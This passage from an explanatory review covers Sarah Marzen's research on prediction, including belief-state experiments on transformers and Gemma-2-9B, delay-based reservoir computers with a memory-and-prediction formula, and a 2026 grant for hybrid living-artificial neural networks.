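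X's comparison also puts the trained networks at a disadvantage. Training stopped once the loss was within 0.02 nats of the optimum (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In the hard version, a predictor that ignored the context and always gave the tokens' average frequencies would have met that standard, so those networks may have learned nothing about the hidden states.

The last row of the table comes from a test of cause and effect. X sorted the activations into four clusters, one for each hidden state, and replaced single activations with ones from other sequences. In the easy version, replacements from a different cluster changed the prediction far more than replacements from the same cluster. X also replaced activations with the average for a chosen state. This replacement reduced the distance between the network's output and the correct output for that state from 0.785 to 0.323, while using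 the average for a wrong state increased it to 0.938.

So these networks do use the information when they predict the next token. X measured the effect of the forced states only at the altered position. The group's argument is about what the network needs for later tokens, and testing whether an altered belief carries over to them would require a different experiment.

### Imperfect predictors

The theorem is about perfect prediction, which real networks don't achieve. A network can lose a distinction that rarely matters and still predict almost as well, so training may not preserve it. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that computational mechanics deals mostly with optimal predictors, and cite Marzen and Crutchfield's 2017 theory of approximate prediction as an exception.

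Feng and Meng, who also cite that theory, calculated how much memory an approximate predictor needs. For HMMs with two hidden states and no impossible transitions, the predictor only needs to store a rounded version of the belief. The memory required grows as log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error in the answer to any question about the future. Rounding errors don't build up, because later updates bring the rounded belief and the true one closer together. Generating text takes more memory because the small errors in each token's probabilities add up. A model whose state depends only on its own output needs memory of order log(T/ε) to produce T tokens. A coarse belief can therefore work nearly as well as an exact one, but this doesn't show that training will find it.

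One can also test the theory on a network's output. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, start from the fact that an optimal predictor's average loss at position ℓ equals the uncertainty left by the tokens before it,

h(ℓ) = H(X_ℓ | X₁, …, X_ℓ₋₁)

For a stationary process, the lowest achievable expected loss on the next token can't increase as the context gets longer. A well-trained network must therefore predict at least as well late in a sequence as early on, and for most processes it will improve. Riechers and colleagues identify this improvement with in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from the prompt, at least for tasks like those in the training data. This follows from the loss alone, without any claim about belief states. The mixed-state presentation can be used to calculate exactly how the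 lowest achievable loss changes with context length, and the loss of their transformers converged to that curve for a range of simple processes.

They also tested non-ergodic data. One case, described in Simplex's report, resembles Crutchfield and Marzen's coin of unknown bias. It uses 29 coins, with probabilities of heads spaced evenly from 1/30 to 29/30, and the network receives flips of one of them.

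Suppose the coin is fair. Before the first flip, an optimal observer gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is correct, and has an expected loss of 1 bit. After one head, the observer considers coins that favour heads more likely and gives another head a probability of 0.66, which raises the expected loss to 1.07 bits. The loss falls again with more flips, and the trained networks showed the same temporary rise. How well a network predicts a fair coin thus depends on the other coins it was trained on. As with Marzen's benchmarks, though, matching the optimal output doesn't show how a network represents its beliefs.

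### From toy processes to a language model

The 2024 experiments used three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues thought a network could reach the minimum loss only if its residual stream had as many dimensions as the smallest generator of the data has states. If so, networks would be far from able to predict natural language optimally.

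Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, showed that far fewer dimensions can be enough. Their data came from five small processes running side by side, three of them versions of Mess3. Each token was one of 432 symbols that stood for a combination of all five outputs, and nothing in the data indicated that the symbols had parts. A single belief about all five processes has 3⁵ = 243 components and varies in 242 dimensions. But if the processes are independent, five separate beliefs with two dimensions each hold the same information in 10 dimensions, because multiplying their probabilities recovers the joint belief.

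The transformers did something very close to this. About 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in their activations, compared with the 135 expected for a joint belief. The result also held when the residual stream was 480 numbers wide, which was enough to hold the joint belief. Each process had its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. Recurrent networks showed a similar pattern, though it was less clean in larger networks.

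The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so keeping them separate loses information. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was high, they used more dimensions, but only later in training.

This answers the objection about size for data that consists of such parts. It is weaker evidence that networks represent beliefs, because in these processes, as in Mess3 on its own, each belief corresponds to exactly one next-token prediction. A network that tracked only the five predictions could be just as compact. How far natural language separates into such parts is also unknown.

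In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) extended the search to a large language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, with a scholarship and computing resources from Simplex. Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text, so Levinson could not fit the activations to them. Levinson instead used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson found 13 groups of related features whose combined activity appeared to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron.

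Such a shape can arise without beliefs, for example if each feature covers its own region of the triangle. If the model represents a mixture of possibilities, the position within the triangle should predict the next token better than any single feature does. This held for 5 of the 13 groups on at least one of two sets of samples, and for none of the three control groups, which Levinson had assembled at random. But there were only three controls, and if the 5 passes had been spread at random among all 16 groups, all three controls would still have failed 29% of the time.

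Levinson also tried to steer the model by pushing its activations towards one corner of a triangle. The best result came from a group of six features that seemed to track grammatical person. A second language model judged that the text had changed as intended 42% of the time, but one of the random groups reached 36%. The six features also failed the prediction test in the middle of the triangle, where a belief would be a real mixture. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and thinks confirming it will require text in which the hidden variable is known.

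## Marzen's public statements on AI and later research

While other researchers looked for belief states in more networks, Marzen continued to study how living and artificial systems compare as predictors. Most of her public remarks on AI are also about this comparison.

### Neurons, humans and networks

In 2022 and 2023 Marzen gave a series of talks titled "How well do neurons, humans, and artificial neural networks predict?" According to Scripps College's *Sarah Marzen*, she gave three of them in autumn 2022, at the research organisation MITRE and at a neural computation institute in San Diego in October, and to biologists in Santa Barbara in November. The other audiences included physicists, mathematicians and computational neuroscientists.

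Before the series, Marzen gave a talk called "Everything's a Reservoir" in December 2021. According to the abstract published by the Flatiron Institute's *CCN Virtual Seminar*, she argued that the brain memorises in order to predict. Her evidence came from time cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular moments after an event. She then used their known properties to improve machine learning algorithms.

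Marzen's CV lists research on prediction by neurons, humans and artificial neural networks. She had worked with Martina Lamberti, Joost le Feber and others on neurons grown in culture, and they titled their 2022 poster with the finding, "Cultured neurons predict their input". A study of people learning sequences was in preparation, and her benchmark work with Riechers and Crutchfield covered artificial networks. When Marzen spoke at Sonoma State University in September 2024, the title had become "How do Neurons, Humans, and Artificial Neural Networks Predict?" According to the abstract, the talk addressed whether they predict efficiently and, if so, how (Sonoma State University, 2024).

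In *The "holy grail" of biophysics*, a post for the Claremont Colleges' Data Science Hub probably written in 2021 or 2022, Marzen wrote that good prediction doesn't always bring understanding. The post describes a project from her time at MIT that used videos of a protein that forms spirals as it moves through starfish eggs. The researchers tried to predict the next frames from the previous ones, and expected that a good predictor would help explain what was happening in the cell. A standard statistical model did quite well, a reservoir computer did better, and an LSTM combined with an image-processing network did best, but the researchers had learned almost nothing about the cell.

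A graduate student then assumed that the protein followed a reaction-diffusion equation, which describes how substances spread and react, so only the reaction term had to be fitted to the data. This model was a little less accurate, but people could interpret it. Marzen concluded that data science needs models with explanatory power.

Interpretability researchers have a similar complaint about neural networks, but they try to understand the network itself, whereas the MIT group replaced it with a simpler model. The MIT group's approach works when someone can guess the right kind of equation, but nobody has such an equation for natural language.

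In July 2023 Marzen and Crutchfield held a five-day workshop, "Sensory Prediction: Engineered and Evolved", at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. The institute's announcement mentions GPT-3, an early large language model, as a famous product of research on prediction. Some participants studied neurons in the retina or the hippocampus, while others designed reservoir computers or trained recurrent networks. Marzen told the institute that the goal was a unifying framework, with a way to measure efficient prediction and a theory of how a system achieves it.

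According to the announcement, the participants' research all shared the idea that one can define what a system must infer in order to predict. The transformer paper by Shai and colleagues starts from the same idea and uses belief states as the definition. Marzen co-wrote that paper, and it is the only known statement of her position on the interpretability programme.

### The Viewpoint on time delays

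On 22 July 2024, two months after the transformer preprint, the magazine *Physics* published Marzen's commentary *Time Delays Improve Performance of Certain Neural Networks*. In it, Marzen explains a result by Seyedkamyar Tavakoli and André Longtin of the University of Ottawa about reservoir computers, a different kind of network from transformers.

Because a reservoir computer's internal connections stay fixed, it can't learn which information to keep and has to store everything it might need. So it usually has to be larger than a fully trained recurrent network to solve the same problem, and at equal size it usually predicts less accurately. Researchers already knew that delaying some of the signals inside a reservoir could reduce the size it needs, but they didn't know which delays to choose.

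Tavakoli and Longtin studied a theoretical reservoir built from oscillators in which light and electrical signals interact. The signal, which has a fixed period called the clock cycle, enters a loop that could be an optical fibre, where the network's nodes delay part of it for a set time. Tavakoli and Longtin varied the number and spacing of the delays, then tested memory and prediction on three standard series, including the chaotic Lorenz system.

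Delays improved both memory and prediction, and each additional delay helped further, but only under certain conditions. When a single delay was as long as the clock cycle, the reservoir lost some of the input and did worse on both.

Marzen considered this a starting point for designing an optimal reservoir. In these tests, reservoirs with more memory also made smaller prediction errors. She pointed out that this correlation is far from inevitable, as her 2017 paper had shown.

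She also suggested that the result could let researchers build a chatbot like ChatGPT from a reservoir computer, a possibility she called largely unexplored. There is little evidence for this. Tavakoli and Longtin tested numerical series but no text, and LSTMs had outperformed every kind of reservoir in Marzen's own benchmark study.

The commentary ends by discussing the brain. Delays usually make living things perform worse. For example, a baseball player who reacts more slowly to the ball is less likely to hit a home run. Marzen asked whether delays could sometimes help, and whether evolution has given the signals between neurons the right delays for making sense of sights and sounds. She left both questions to further work.

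In *What to Do with Experimental Data*, a guide for experimental scientists from late 2024, Marzen lists transformers among the tools for predicting time series and describes them as "the underlying force behind ChatGPT". She recommends starting with simpler methods. She and a student had used linear regression to predict the weight of mice from their behaviour, such as how often they were active during the day.

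### A formula for memory and prediction

Marzen then took up the question of delays in her own research. Mullarkey and Marzen (2025), in *New analytic formulae for memory and prediction functions in reservoir computers*, derived a formula for how well a linear reservoir with delays remembers and predicts its input. Here x(t) is the input and s(t) is the reservoir's state, the reverse of the letters in the 2017 paper:

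ds/dt = Σ Kⱼ s(t − Tⱼ) + v x(t)

Each Tⱼ is a delay, Kⱼ is the strength of the delayed signal, and v is the strength of the input. As in 2017, the analysis uses the squared correlation between the reservoir's state now and the input at a time τ from now, written m(τ). The area under m(τ) is the memory capacity for negative τ and the predictive capacity for positive τ.

One can estimate m(τ) by running a simulation, but the formula needs only two ingredients. The input's power spectrum, P(ω), describes how much of its variation occurs at each frequency ω. The reservoir's transfer function, H(ω), describes how strongly, and with what lag, the reservoir responds to each frequency. It follows from the equation above:

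H(ω) = v / (iω − Σ Kⱼ e^(−iωTⱼ))

A delay of Tⱼ becomes a factor that oscillates with frequency. Putting the two together gives

m(τ) = [∫ e^(−iωτ) P(ω) H(ω) dω]² / [∫ P(ω) |H(ω)|² dω × ∫ P(ω) dω]

The numerator comes from the correlation between the state and the shifted input. The denominator corrects for how much each varies, so the result is always between 0 and 1.

Mullarkey and Marzen tested the formula on the position of a weight on a spring, damped by friction and pushed about by random noise. Part of this motion is predictable, and its power spectrum is known exactly. The test reservoir followed the rule

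ds/dt = −K Σ [s(t − Tᵢ) − x(t)]

With one delay T, the reservoir's state stops changing when its value from time T ago equals the current input. If that held at every moment, the current state would equal the input at time T from now, and the reservoir would predict perfectly. Noise makes perfect prediction impossible, but the rule pushes the state toward it.

The formula matched a simulation with delays of 1, 2 and 3. It also handled a delay of π, which is hard to simulate because an irrational delay gives the reservoir infinitely many dimensions. The formula also agreed well with results for a nonlinear reservoir, though Mullarkey and Marzen had chosen settings that made it almost linear. They expect the approximation to fail for reservoirs that oscillate or behave chaotically on their own.

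They then compared reservoirs with no delay, one delay and three delays. Delays improved memory and prediction, as Tavakoli and Longtin had found for nonlinear reservoirs. The delays didn't need careful tuning because this reservoir has no natural oscillation that a badly chosen delay could interfere with.

A weakness of the comparison is that the rule adds a term of strength K for every delay, so going from one delay to three also triples the total connection strength. The first three rows of this table apply the formula to the settings in the paper. The last row is an extra case with no delay and K tripled.

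| Reservoir | K | Predictive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| One delay, of 1 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Three delays, of 1, 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| No delay | 0.6 | 1.16 |

A reservoir with stronger connections and no delay predicts almost as well as one with three delays. A reservoir that only copied the current input would do better than all four, with a predictive capacity of 2.25. Delays themselves therefore seem to contribute little to prediction in this example.

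The formula is more useful for showing what such reservoirs do. All the reservoirs compared are low-pass filters, which let slow changes through and dampen fast ones. Multiple delays add ripples to the filter's response, so choosing delays means choosing a filter that suits the input.

Mullarkey and Marzen hope the formula will lead to design rules for nonlinear reservoirs. They don't propose using it to find the best linear reservoir, because the Wiener filter already sets the limit on what any linear reservoir can predict. The formula is hard to apply to real data. When they estimated the power spectrum from samples of the input, the estimate differed significantly from the true spectrum, and a simple numerical version of the integral gave negative values, which a squared correlation can't have.

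Their introduction is more cautious about reservoirs than the *Physics* commentary was. They describe LSTMs and transformers as more successful, and suggest that understanding reservoirs better could help reservoirs compete.

### The 2026 statement and Hybrid Adaptive Networks

Marzen made her most direct public statement about the risks of AI on 19 February 2026, when Scripps College's *Newsroom* announced a federal grant to a team that includes her. The team plans to build Hybrid Adaptive Networks, computing systems that join living and artificial neural networks.

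In *Scripps Physicist Helps Research Team Win Major Federal Grant Advancing Energy-Efficient AI*, Pintor quotes Marzen as saying that conversations about AI often focus on its promise and its risks, and that she takes "those concerns seriously". Marzen believes researchers have a responsibility to think carefully about what they are building, put guardrails in place, and design technologies that are "limited, transparent, and aligned with societal good".

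Marzen then connected the project's focus on energy-efficient systems for specific tasks with sustainability and responsible innovation. She said that reducing AI's environmental footprint "while being intentional about its capabilities" would be a meaningful step forward for science and society. By "limited" she probably meant built for particular tasks. AI safety researchers often use "aligned" as a technical term for systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend, but nothing in the article suggests that Marzen meant it that way. She didn't say which risks concerned her most or what the guardrails should be, and she wasn't discussing interpretability.

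The money comes from a US Army Research Office programme for multidisciplinary research teams. Scripps College gives the amount as 7.5 million dollars. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads MURI to Build Smarter Artificial Intelligence* names Marzen as one of five leaders. The other four are at Maryland and include the physicist Wolfgang Losert. According to Pintor, Marzen contributes expertise in how patterns of connections in neural systems produce particular functions. She had already worked with Lamberti and le Feber on estimating the functional connections between cultured neurons.

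The project's full title is "Joint Engineering of Living and Artificial Neural Networks for Context-Dependent Learning and Prediction". According to the University of Maryland's *Hybrid AI*, living networks would contribute learning that adapts to context and uses little energy, while artificial ones would contribute speed, precision and reproducibility. The university's longer announcement focuses more on algorithms inspired by living cells, so it's unclear how much of the computing the cells themselves would do.

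Much of the biological interest is in astrocytes, star-shaped brain cells that communicate over seconds, while neurons communicate over milliseconds. In earlier work, Losert's group simulated networks in which artificial neurons handled fast signals and artificial astrocytes combined information over longer periods. The networks that learned fastest had about twice as many astrocytes as neurons. The University of Maryland describes this ratio as close to the human brain's, but says in the same announcement that neurons make up about half of all brain cells, which would leave at most one astrocyte per neuron.

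The group also developed an algorithm called rhythmic sharing, in which the strengths of a network's connections rise and fall rhythmically, like activity in astrocytes. In simulated data from a water treatment plant under cyberattack and from failing jet engines, the algorithm detected warning signs earlier and more reliably than existing AI tools. The university reports results on learning and detection but no measurements of energy use, so the energy saving that Marzen and Scripps emphasise is still a goal.
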